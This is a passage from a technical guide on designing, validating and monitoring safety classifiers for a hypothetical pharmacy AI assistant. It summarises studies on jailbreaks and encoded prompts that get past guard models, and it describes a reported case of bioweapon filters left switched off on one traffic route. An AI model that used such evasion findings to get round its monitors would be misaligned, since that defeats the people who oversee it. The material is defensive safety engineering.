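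The answer to the fourth question is therefore no, and the pharmacy has to change the process. Software could copy each dose from a table that pharmacists maintain, and a fixed rule could block any answer containing a different amount. But a rule that checks amounts can't catch "Yes, that's fine" in reply to a question about sixteen tablets. If one dangerous answer in 20 contains no amount, about 183 a year will be left for the classifier to catch, and it will miss about 18 of them.

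The pharmacy would still be far above its limit of one dangerous answer a year. It could have software answer every question about an amount with the maximum from the table, or pass such questions to a pharmacist. Either change would make the assistant less pleasant to use. The pharmacy could instead accept more than one dangerous answer a year, but it would have to record and defend that decision.

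### Another customer's records

The critical control for this hazard is a permission check rather than a classifier. Suppose a customer asks what a neighbour ordered last week, or the model gets a digit wrong in an account number. An input classifier might flag the question about the neighbour, but it would miss the wrong digit because it runs before the model makes that error. A classifier that looks for personal data in the answer doesn't help much either, because a list of medicines looks the same whether it belongs to the customer or the neighbour.

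The permission check compares the account in the lookup request with the logged-in account and refuses the request if they differ. If a daughter manages her father's prescriptions, the pharmacy can store his authorisation, and the check can consult it. Ordinary software can do all this exactly. General good practice does not cover this lookup, no later step can replace the check, and the check reduces the hazard to an acceptable level as long as it works.

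### Unrequested orders and misuse

Which controls on orders are critical depends on how the pharmacy defines the hazard. If the hazard is that a customer receives medicine without a valid prescription, or that a parcel goes to a stranger, fixed rules on prescription, quantity and address contain both, so those rules are critical. The classifier that compares the order with the customer's message prevents some unwanted refills, but the pharmacy can treat it as good practice rather than a critical control. If the pharmacy also considers an unwanted refill a significant hazard, it would need another critical control, such as keeping leaflet text away from the model that places orders.

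Misuse is harder to rate, because someone who wants dangerous help can keep rewording a request, and past cases may not predict the next attempt. Suppose the pharmacy tests with deliberate attacks and decides that at most 2% of serious attempts may succeed. Its input classifier misses 10% and its exchange classifier misses 5%, so neither is enough alone. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of attempts get past both, and the pair meets the limit. At a correlation of 0.43, which Yang's results imply for two Claude judges, 3.3% get past both, and the pair fails. The tree marks both classifiers as critical only if the pair meets the limit, so the pharmacy has to test them on the same requests before relying on the tree's result.

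A nightly log review is not critical here, since it can't stop an answer that someone has already read.

### Do general harm categories miss the hazards of a particular field?

Many guard models learn a general list of harms, which may not include the hazards in the pharmacy's table. *Cooking Up Risks* (2026) examined a similar problem in food safety. Luo, Wen and colleagues took 356 rules based on FDA guidance and had GPT-5 write questions that someone trying to make people ill might ask. After screening, they kept 2,124 malicious questions about contamination, preparation, temperature, hygiene and storage, along with 1,000 harmless ones. They used eight jailbreak methods to produce 16,992 disguised versions of the malicious questions.

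Twelve language models gave harmful answers to an average of 11.6% of the plain malicious questions and 25.5% of the disguised ones. The average was 60.6% when each model faced the jailbreak that worked best against it. Disguised questions about temperature drew the highest rate of harmful answers from all twelve models. Another language model judged the answers. Luo and colleagues reviewed 184 answers it had rated partly harmful and agreed with 77% of those ratings, so the published rates may be somewhat too high.

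They also tested four general guard models and FoodGuard-4B, a version of Qwen3Guard 4B that they fine-tuned on food safety. The averages below come from the paper's results for each jailbreak. The three jailbreaks that encode the text are in a separate column, since a guard model may miss those questions because it can't decode them.

| Guard model | Harmless questions flagged | Caught, three jailbreaks that encode the text | Caught, five other jailbreaks |
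|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 1.8% | 45.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.8% | 5.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 2.2% | 9.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 9.2% | 36.3% | 94.3% |
| FoodGuard-4B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 96.9% |

The general guard models caught 55.8% of malicious questions across all eight jailbreaks. Luo and colleagues conclude that general guard models miss food hazards, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models missed questions because the hazards were unfamiliar or because the wording was disguised. They report no results for the guard models on the plain malicious questions, which would have helped tell these causes apart. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 94% of the questions that were not encoded, so a general guard model can recognise many food hazards. However, it also flagged 9.2% of harmless food questions.

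Comparing FoodGuard-4B with its base model gives stronger evidence for training on a particular field. Fine-tuning raised the catch rate on unencoded questions from 72.9% to 96.9%, with no false alarms on 500 harmless questions. But the training data included three of the eight jailbreaks, so some of the improvement may come from learning to recognize those jailbreaks. The researchers did not test harmless questions in two of the encodings, so the model may flag any text in those encodings, regardless of its content.

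Luo and colleagues did not test unsafe answers to ordinary questions, so their results are less relevant to dangerous dose advice. *ExpGuard* is more relevant because it reports that one older guard model missed most harmful medical answers at a 1% false positive rate. The pharmacy should write test cases for each row of its own hazard table, including ordinary questions, and should not assume that a category called "medical" or "self-harm" covers those hazards.

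### System-theoretic process analysis of the same assistant

The decision tree looks at one hazard and one step at a time, so it can overlook problems between steps or between teams. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can find such problems because it maps how people and software control each other. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI in a guideline called PHASE, which has four steps:

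1. List the losses that matter to the people affected, and the conditions that could cause them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and feedback coming back up.
3. For each command, ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these failures might occur.

Rismani and colleagues tried this on a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The image generators have one classifier for prompts and another for images. Using eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, they identified several ways these safeguards could fail even if both classifiers worked as built. Developers might choose a threshold that lets too many harmful images through, or receive incomplete safety requirements. The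 responsible-AI analyst might have too little time to review the data before launch. The model's developers might have no way to report problems to the people who assembled the dataset. Retraining could also give the model abilities that its existing filters don't cover. These are possible failures, and the paper doesn't report how often they occur.

In the pharmacy, one command is the exchange classifier's instruction to withhold an answer. If the command never comes, the customer reads a dangerous dose. If it comes late, a streamed answer may already be on the screen. If staff lower the threshold during a medicine recall and forget to raise it afterwards, the assistant keeps refusing ordinary questions.

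A wrongly withheld answer can also be dangerous. Suppose a customer has taken too many tablets and asks what to do, and the classifier blocks the reply because it discusses an overdose. The customer may be harmed, whereas a factory that throws away safe chicken only loses money. The hazard table therefore needs a separate row for "the assistant withholds urgent advice". A team that used only the decision tree could easily miss this hazard, because the tree tests controls against hazards the team has already listed.

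The control diagram would also show missing feedback, a problem that doesn't belong to any single step between prompt and log. Pharmacists might hear from customers about bad answers but have no regular way to tell the engineer who sets the threshold. The company that supplies the main model might update it without telling the pharmacy.

STPA's disadvantage is that it produces long results. For the sepsis system alone, Rismani and colleagues listed 33 unsafe control actions, and their guideline leaves turning such findings into safety requirements for a later stage. Their three case studies also don't measure whether the analysis prevented harm. The pharmacy could use STPA to find hazards and then use the decision tree to choose the few controls that need constant attention.

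### Ranking controls by strength

Workplace-safety specialists use the hierarchy of controls, which ranks five kinds of control from most to least reliable. It was made for physical hazards, but it fits the pharmacy reasonably well.

| Level | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Give the assistant no route to other customers' records |
| Substitution: use something less dangerous | Copy doses from a table instead of letting the model write them |
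| Engineering controls: put a barrier in the way | Permission checks and classifiers |
| Administrative controls: change how people work | Have a pharmacist review certain answers |
| Protective equipment: protect the exposed person | Tell customers to check the leaflet |

An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never discuss other customers", is closest to an administrative control because it works only if the model follows it.

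The decision tree leads to a redesign only when the existing controls fall short. The permission check on records is adequate, so a team using the tree would mark it as critical and move on. A team using the ranking would first ask why the assistant can request other people's records at all. The login software could instead open a connection that gives access only to the current customer's data. That software would still have to choose the right customer, but a confused or misled model could no longer request another customer's record.

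The ranking is less useful for comparing barriers. It puts an exact permission check on the same level as a classifier that misses one harmful case in ten, although only one of them might be good enough to be a critical control. The pharmacy still needs to measure how well each barrier works.

### Keeping a hazard log

The hazard table will go out of date as customers find new uses, suppliers change their models and staff learn from mistakes. A hazard log is a lasting record of the hazards, the controls for each one and the changes made to either. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), proposes including such a log in the public description of an AI system. Each hazard would get an identifier containing the year and a running number, much as security flaws do. Its entry would also give its probability and describe the safeguards against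 it.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate this with an invented health chatbot. Monitoring detects a rise in complaints, and staff find that questions worded in a certain way draw dangerous medical advice. They give the hazard a number, make the guard model more sensitive to such questions, and change the chatbot's instructions. After testing, they publish a new version of the record that links the hazard to both changes. Software can also read the record and block a release if a hazard has no recorded mitigation status or if the release would bring back an older version of a guard model.

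The proposal relies on companies issuing their own hazard numbers, since no central body issues them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion. They also record probability but not severity, because they say the impact depends on where a system is used. The pharmacy knows where its assistant is used, so it should record both.

The log should also record the answers to the four questions for each control, with the reasons. Suppose the pharmacy decides that the input classifier is not critical for some hazard because the exchange classifier is good enough by itself. If an engineer later wants to remove the exchange classifier to save money, the log will show that the pharmacy first has to repeat the questions for the input classifier.

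## How is a classifier's threshold set and shown to work?

The pharmacy's plan against misuse now depends on two classifiers. The pharmacy has to choose a threshold for each classifier, then show that it misses few enough harmful cases at that setting. In HACCP, this evidence is called validation. Whether a learned score can serve as a critical limit at all is a separate question.

### Moving the threshold

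Lowering a threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and scored 100 harmful and 100 harmless records with each. Two use small, older models (BERT and GPT-2), and one uses the larger Llama 3.1 8B. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published results.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful records missed | Harmless records flagged |
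|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 14 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0 | 3 |

BERT caught the last 14 harmful records only by flagging 53 more harmless ones. The useful range of thresholds also differs between models, so a pharmacy that replaces its classifier can't keep the old threshold.

Kezins and colleagues chose the higher threshold for BERT and GPT-2 with Youden's index, which maximises the catch rate minus the false positive rate. This gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. But if one message in 100,000 is harmful, a percentage point of false alarms affects about 100,000 times as many messages as a percentage point of misses. The pharmacy should instead decide how many wrongly blocked customers it would accept to stop one more harmful exchange. If it would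 accept 500, it should keep lowering the threshold until catching one more harmful exchange would add more than 500 false alarms.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that catching more harm always makes a system somewhat less useful, because the guardrail blocks harmless requests, weakens answers or adds delay. They compared commercial and open guardrails on sets of harmless prompts and sets of attacks. Microsoft's Azure service had a perfect F1 score on three of the five harmless sets but only 0.010 on one attack set. Amazon's Bedrock scored 0.994 on a set of advanced jailbreaks but 0.112 on a set of harmless role-play prompts, which would mean that it let through only about 6% of those prompts. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the guardrail, asking it to reason before giving a verdict raised the average delay on attacks from 2.2 to 8.6 seconds.

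These results show large differences between products, but they don't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. Kumar and colleagues tested each product at one setting, so they did not measure the effect of moving a threshold. They work for Enkrypt AI, whose own service scored at least 0.84 on every set with a delay of about 0.05 seconds. If that result is right, it counts against their hypothesis. In the table above, the Llama classifier also makes fewer errors of both kinds than BERT at its higher threshold. Moving a single classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other, but a better classifier can reduce both.

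### Calibrating on harmless traffic

Harmless messages are plentiful and harmful ones are scarce, so developers often fix the false positive rate first and then measure how much harm the classifier misses. Suppose the pharmacy wants to flag 0.05% of harmless messages. It scores 20,000 of them and puts the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. (Mistral's claim that its scores are calibrated uses the word in a different sense.)

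Ten messages are a small basis for a threshold, because a count of ten in 20,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.09%. The pharmacy should use more messages if it can.

The threshold also depends on which harmless messages the pharmacy uses to set it. Cunningham and colleagues set their separate classifiers and their single exchange classifier to refuse the same share of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, both systems refused a smaller share, and one refused about twice as much as the other. They could as easily have refused a larger share than on WildChat.

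*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a much larger discrepancy for activation probes. When the threshold was set using harmless prompts with alarming words, one probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the main model refused only 4% of them. When the threshold was set using the jailbreak-style prompts instead, the probes caught less harm than the model's own refusals.

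Harmless test prompts that sound dangerous can also make a classifier look worse than it would be in use. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical safety, tested two language models as classifiers on 464 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection written to sound dangerous. Claude Sonnet missed 0.86% of the harmful prompts and flagged 16% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4.1-mini missed 5.4% and flagged 45%. The paper concludes that even the better classifier would flag one in six legitimate queries in a live service, but this holds only if patients' questions sound as alarming as the XSTest prompts.

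The pharmacy should therefore calibrate on its own customers' messages. It doesn't have to label all 20,000, because if one message in 100,000 is harmful, the chance that the sample contains any is only about 18%. Someone should still read the highest-scoring messages, because a harmful one would probably be among them.

That reader will have to make some difficult judgments. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a small guard model, reports that an inspection of some of the model's false positives found many of the benchmark labels debatable. Some prompts labeled safe asked about lethal methods or covert poisoning. The paper concludes that the model's actual false positive rate is lower than its benchmark score suggests. This is plausible, but the developers were judging their own model.

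### When harm is rare

A classifier with a very low false positive rate can still be wrong nearly every time it flags something. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Among 10 million exchanges, 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95 of those, but it also flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so only 95 of its roughly 5,095 flags, or 1.9%, are right.

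The general formula uses b for the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), c for the share of harmful exchanges caught, and f for the false positive rate:

share of flags that are right = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f)

The table keeps the same classifier and changes only how common harm is.

| Harmful exchanges | Harmful flagged, per 10 million | Harmless flagged, per 10 million | Share of flags that are right |
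|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 65.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that because break-ins to computer systems are so rare, the false alarm rate limits how well software can detect them. Axelsson illustrated this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

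Catching more harm would hardly raise the share of the pharmacy's flags that are right. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, that share would be only 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level instead would raise it to 16%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 105,000, which is roughly the base rate.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against impersonation and fraud, makes the same calculation and recommends two remedies. Companies rarely know the base rate, so they should report the share of flags that are correct for a range of plausible base rates. They can also raise the base rate by checking only decisions where harm is likely.

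If all the harmful exchanges at the pharmacy are among the 10% that mention controlled medicines, a classifier that checks only those would flag about 500 harmless exchanges instead of 5,000, and 16% of its flags would be right. This assumes that the false positive rate stays the same, but these messages are harder to classify, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

### Blocking, escalating and reviewing

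Automatic blocking can be justified even when few flags are correct. In the example, the service blocks about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops, but that is only one in 2,000 harmless exchanges. A customer who sends 20 messages a year has about a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked once. That may be acceptable for stopping dangerous misuse if the customer can rephrase the question or reach a pharmacist. A flag would be a poor reason to close an account or report someone to the police, because about 98% of the people flagged would be innocent.

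Escalation can make the flags much more reliable. If a second classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 50 harmless exchanges remain, so 64% of the final flags are correct. But the harmless exchanges it receives are the ones the first classifier wrongly flagged, so the second may wrongly flag more than 1% of them. If it flags 20%, 1,000 harmless exchanges remain and only 8% of the final flags are correct. The pharmacy therefore has to measure the second classifier on exchanges that the first has flagged.

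People can review the flags if there are few enough. A pharmacy with 100,000 messages a day would take 100 days to reach 10 million, so a reviewer would see about 51 flags a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about two and a half hours and turn up roughly one harmful exchange. The bigger difficulty is probably attention, because a reviewer who finds 50 false alarms for each real case may start to skim, like the testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests.

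*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how a company that acts on every signal pays for many false alarms, while one that ignores the signals gets nothing from its detector. The paper proposes policies under which the company waits before acting. The pharmacy could similarly suspend an account only after several flags. Even then, it would need to check for ordinary explanations, since a nurse who asks about overdoses for work could collect several flags in a week. Waiting doesn't work for a dangerous answer, which the service has to stop before the customer reads it.

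### How much a clean test can show

Suppose the pharmacy runs 300 harmful test cases through its classifier and the classifier catches all of them. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, and at higher rates the chance would be smaller. The test therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the miss rate.

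If a test of n cases has no misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by n. A single miss in 300 cases would raise it from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

| Claim about the miss rate, at 95% confidence | Test cases needed if the classifier misses none |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | about 150 |
| Below 1% | about 300 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| Below 0.03% | about 10,000 |

The first row is enough to test the pharmacy's misuse limit, which allows at most 2% of serious attempts to succeed. The pharmacy would need the last row to show that a classifier alone keeps dangerous dose advice down to one case a year. Pharmacists would have to write and check 10,000 dangerous exchanges for that test, which is another reason to redesign that part of the service instead.

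The same arithmetic applies to false positives. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.42%, which comes from one flag among 238 harmless prompts. The upper 95% confidence bound on that rate is about 2%. On 10 million harmless exchanges, a rate of 0.42% would produce 42,000 false alarms, and a rate of 2% would produce 200,000.

The bound also assumes that the test cases are independent. If the pharmacy writes ten versions of each of 30 requests, it has 300 cases, but the classifier may treat all ten versions of a request alike. If it always does, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%. The bound also doesn't hold if the pharmacy fixes each miss and reruns the same test until none remain, so the final test needs new cases.

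Even a perfectly run test covers only inputs like those in it. If the pharmacy samples its cases from past misuse, the 1% applies to similar misuse, but not to inputs from someone who deliberately searches for cases the classifier misses.

### Guarantees from calibration data

Statistical risk control sets and tests a threshold in one procedure. The pharmacy first chooses the highest miss rate it will accept and how sure it wants to be that the true rate is no higher. It then tries different thresholds on labelled harmful cases and calculates an upper bound on the miss rate for each. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the accepted rate, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless traffic.

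*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) extends this to guardrails without a score. Many companies use a general language model as a judge and receive only "block" or "allow", so they have no threshold to move, but they can change the judge's instructions. Jawad and colleagues therefore generate 20 versions and test them all on the same labelled cases.

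Testing 20 versions gives 20 chances for a bad one to look good by luck. Jawad and colleagues therefore divide the accepted 10% chance of error by 20 and test each version at 0.5%. At that level, a version tested on the 149 certification attacks in one of their datasets could miss at most five (3.4%) and still show that its miss rate is below 10%. None of the 20 versions qualified on that dataset with either of the two judges.

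A second method rewrites the instructions using the test results, which it accesses only through a restricted procedure so that repeated use doesn't void the guarantee. It found acceptable instructions in all twelve prompt-injection settings, while the simpler method failed in four. In every certified case, the miss rate on fresh test data stayed at or below the chosen limit. When Jawad and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 random divisions of one dataset and a limit of 20%, they certified instructions in 49, all of which stayed within the limit.

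The guarantee came with many false alarms. With missed injections limited to 10%, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge under the chosen instructions, blocked 42% of harmless documents. With a limit of 30%, it still blocked 14%. Much of this is because the task is hard for these judges, but both rates are far above the 0.05% of harmless traffic that a pharmacy might want to flag.

Jawad and colleagues state that the labelled cases must come from the same population as future traffic. The guarantee lapses if the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model changes, so a supplier's routine model update would be enough to end it. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the guardrail. The 10% chance of error refers to the draw of labelled cases, so up to one in ten pharmacies that followed the procedure could end up with a guardrail that exceeds its limit.

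### Proofs about regions inside a classifier

Formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that covers every point in a region, instead of a sample of cases. Nobody has a good definition of "all harmful texts", so Kezins and colleagues define the region inside the classifier. A classifier of this kind turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer calculates a score from them. The researchers collected these lists for 10,000 harmful records, drew a box around them, and calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box.

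The lowest score is easy to find. For each number in the list, one takes the smallest value in the box if its weight is positive and the largest if its weight is negative:

z_min = sum of min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i) + b

Here w_i is the weight, l_i and u_i are the lower and upper edges of the box, and b is a constant. For example, take two numbers with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. If the first number runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, the lowest total is 2·1 − 1·4 = −2. This total gives a score of 12%, so at a threshold of 50% the box contains a gap, meaning a point that the classifier would pass.

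Kezins and colleagues found gaps in all three of their classifiers, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones. A gap alone does not prove that harmful text can get past the classifier, because a point in the box may not correspond to any possible text, and the researchers cannot turn a point back into words. They did find real harmful records that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold in use, but they found these through ordinary testing, by scoring the records. The large box encloses all 10,000 records, so one such record is enough to guarantee a gap.

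Even if the single box for the Llama classifier had had no gaps, a proof about it would have covered only the 23% of new harmful records that fell inside it. The method also checks only the last layer, so it doesn't prove that the rest of the model puts harmful text inside the box.

They also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions and calculated what share of each lies above the threshold. The shares were 55% for BERT, 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the test in which Llama caught all 100 harmful records. If a fifth of harmful records scored below the threshold, the chance of catching all 100 would be about one in five billion. The bell shape probably fits the data badly. Formal verification may become useful for guardrails, but for now the pharmacy would learn more from additional test cases.

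### Unfamiliar attacks, fields and languages

Classifiers often do much worse on data from sources they weren't trained on. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, LightGBM and at least one other classifier missed most attacks from the five unfamiliar collections. The last column is calculated from their published precision and recall, and is based on only 100 harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Attacks caught, familiar sources | Attacks caught, unfamiliar sources | Harmless prompts flagged, unfamiliar sources |
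|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| LightGBM | 95.9% | 26.0% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 95.5% | 27.0% | 7% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 95.5% | 47.9% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 97.1% | 66.5% | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 95.6% | 97.5% | 41% |

All six perform nearly the same on familiar sources, so that test would not have helped to choose between them. Mamba seems to be the exception on unfamiliar sources, but it flagged about 41% of the harmless prompts there, compared with about 4% on familiar data. Its training data were also larger and different, and may have included prompts from the five test collections. Such overlap can make a large difference. Gemma's F1 score on the same test rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when its training data covered all nine collections.

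*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful queries and almost none of the harmless ones. The paper suggests that the service's training data didn't cover disguised medical harm well. But a high threshold could produce the same pattern, and testing at a single threshold can't show which explanation is right. The pharmacy should therefore ask a supplier for scores as well as verdicts.

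Long conversations can also be unfamiliar to a classifier. In *MultiTurnPSB*, a classifier's accuracy fell to 48.5% by the fourth turn of an attack. Attaching a warning to the prompts it flagged still cut the share of unsafe answers at that turn from 78.8% to 26.6%.

Guardrails also tend to perform worse in languages other than English, which *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tries to explain. If some of the pharmacy's customers write in Polish, 300 clean trials in English don't bound the miss rate in Polish. The pharmacy needs another 300 cases in Polish, written by someone who knows how Polish speakers ask about medicines.

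## How are control points monitored, and what happens when one fails?

A validated threshold protects customers only while the classifier runs on every exchange, in the version that the pharmacy tested. The pharmacy therefore has to check that the classifier is running and, separately, that it still detects the harm. In a chicken factory, one thermometer reading nearly covers both checks, because it measures the heat that kills the *Salmonella*. But a classifier can score every message on time and still fail to detect the harm.

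### Is the classifier running on all the traffic?

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run for eleven months on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. A flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer.

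The pharmacy could find a gap like this by comparing the number of answers the model server sent with the number of exchanges the classifier scored. At Anthropic the two would have differed by about 400,000 a day. The first count has to come from a system the classifier's settings can't affect, such as the server's log or, for a rented model, the supplier's bill. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) proposes a stricter version in which a separate service writes an unalterable receipt for each request before letting it through, and software later matches the receipts against the model's outputs.

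Some gaps are intentional. Anthropic lets certain users work without classifier restrictions on model output, and the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 runs, with classifiers deliberately off, show how a model behaves without them. If the pharmacy lists its exemptions, it can subtract them from the difference between the two counts, and anything left over is a fault.

| Signal | What the pharmacy records | Fault it can reveal |
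|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers sent, minus exchanges scored and listed exemptions | A route that bypasses the classifier |
| Version | Classifier, policy text and threshold behind each score | An unannounced update, or an old threshold on a new classifier |
| Delay | Time taken by the slowest 1% of checks | Checks that are about to run out of time |
| Errors | Checks that ended without a score, and what the service did next | Software that treats a missing score as a pass |

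The pharmacy should count coverage separately for the website, the app and every other route. Suppose 0.1% of its 100,000 daily messages go unscored. An attacker can't rely on these gaps if they occur at random, but if all 100 messages come through one forgotten staff tool, anyone with access to that tool can use the assistant without a guardrail.

The developer also has to know that the route exists. The Next Web reports that Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open. Counting traffic at the model server serves the same purpose as a HACCP team's walk through the factory, because the count includes traffic from routes missing from the system diagram.

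### What the flag rate can reveal

Many teams would look first at the flag rate, which is easy to plot. A control chart, a standard tool of factory quality control, gives a range within which a count should normally stay. Suppose a large service handles 1 million exchanges a day and its classifier usually flags 0.05% of them, about the rate of Anthropic's production system. It should flag 500 a day. If exchanges are independent, the standard deviation is:

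√(n·p·(1 − p)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.9995) ≈ 22.4

The usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the average, or about 433 and 567 here. If nothing has changed, a daily count will fall outside them by chance about once a year. A count outside the limits is a reason to investigate, but it can have many causes.

| Flags in a day | Possible cause | How staff can check |
|---|---|---|
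| Below 433 | Some traffic bypasses the classifier | Compare answers sent with exchanges scored |
| | Someone changed the version or threshold | Read the version record |
| | Customers ask fewer sensitive questions | Compare the day's topics with earlier days |
| | People have found wording that the classifier misses | Review unflagged exchanges |
| Above 567 | A medicine recall prompts worried questions | Read a sample of the flags |
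| | One person or program sends many attacks | Count flags per account |
| | An update to the main model changed its answers | Compare the dates |
| | Staff are running a red-team exercise | Ask them |

The count also changes when a company deliberately changes its settings. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company intentionally launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a company later relaxes such a setting, its old limits no longer apply and it has to calculate new ones.

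A count within the limits is weak evidence that the control point is working. If 10% of traffic stopped reaching the classifier, the expected count would fall to 450, but the count would drop below 433 on only about one day in five. A loss of detection could also go unnoticed. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, only about ten of the day's 500 flags are correct. A classifier that could no longer recognise harm but kept flagging the same harmless exchanges would still produce about 490 flags, which is within the limits. A chart for Anthropic's feedback platforms would have shown no drop, because the classifiers never ran there.

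The pharmacy, with a tenth of the traffic, would expect 50 flags a day and have limits of about 29 and 71. It could lose a third of its coverage and stay within those limits on four days out of five. The limits should probably be even wider, because flags are not independent. One worried customer may rephrase a blocked question six times. The pharmacy can allow for this by calculating the limits from several months of its own counts instead of the formula.

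### Test inputs with known answers

Factories judge a metal detector by testing it, rather than by how often it sounds. At the start of a shift and at set intervals, a worker sends a pack containing a small metal ball of known size down the belt and checks that the machine detects the ball and pushes the pack off. If it doesn't, staff hold everything that has passed since the last successful test and run it through again once the detector works.

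The pharmacy can do the same with harmful exchanges that the classifier should flag. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly running such inputs through a filter and treating the filter as compromised as soon as one gets through. That rule suits cases that scored far above the threshold during validation, since a working classifier should never miss them.

A harmful question alone doesn't test an exchange classifier properly, because the main model will usually refuse it, leaving no harmful answer for the classifier to read. The test has to insert a prepared harmful answer after the model, just as the factory puts its metal ball in a finished pack rather than waiting for the slicer to break. It should also confirm that the service withheld the answer and logged the flag.

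Test messages must take the same path through the service as customers' messages. If the pharmacy marks its tests with a special setting, that setting may change how the service treats them, as the internal flag did at Anthropic. It is safer to keep the list of test messages outside the service and remove those messages from the statistics afterwards. Each route needs its own tests, because a test through the website would pass even if the staff tool had no classifier.

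Anthropic's feedback platforms had something close to such tests, but no one used them that way. When the company later searched the affected conversations, it found 1,197 transcripts that a model rated high risk for biological harm. According to The Next Web, 378 of these came from red-teaming outside Anthropic's teams. Checking whether those exchanges raised flags might have revealed the gap months earlier.

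Clear-cut test cases show that a classifier is on, but it could get worse at difficult cases and still pass. To detect that, the pharmacy needs fresh difficult cases and a statistical limit on the miss rate. It validated its two misuse classifiers against a limit of 2% by requiring no misses in 150 cases. That rule would be too strict as a weekly check, because a pair that really misses 0.5% of cases, well within the limit, would miss at least one of the 150 in about half of all weeks.

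If staff instead acted only on four or more misses, the good pair would cause a false alarm in fewer than one week in 100. A pair whose miss rate had risen to 5% would set off the alarm in more than nine weeks out of ten. A pair with a miss rate of exactly 2% would set it off in only about one week in three, so a small decline could take a month or more to show up.

Repeating a few old cases is still useful for a rented classifier. The same text should get almost the same score from the same version, so a sudden change suggests that the supplier has altered something. The pharmacy would have to run its fresh cases to find out whether the supplier improved the classifier or broke it. Microsoft tells customers who use its content filter to do their own testing in any case.

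### Looking for misses in unflagged traffic

Known-answer tests cover only harms that someone thought of. To find the others, reviewers have to read exchanges that the classifier passed. Choosing them at random is hopeless when misses are rare. Suppose the classifier misses five harmful exchanges in every 10 million. The number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 5/10,000,000) ≈ 6 million

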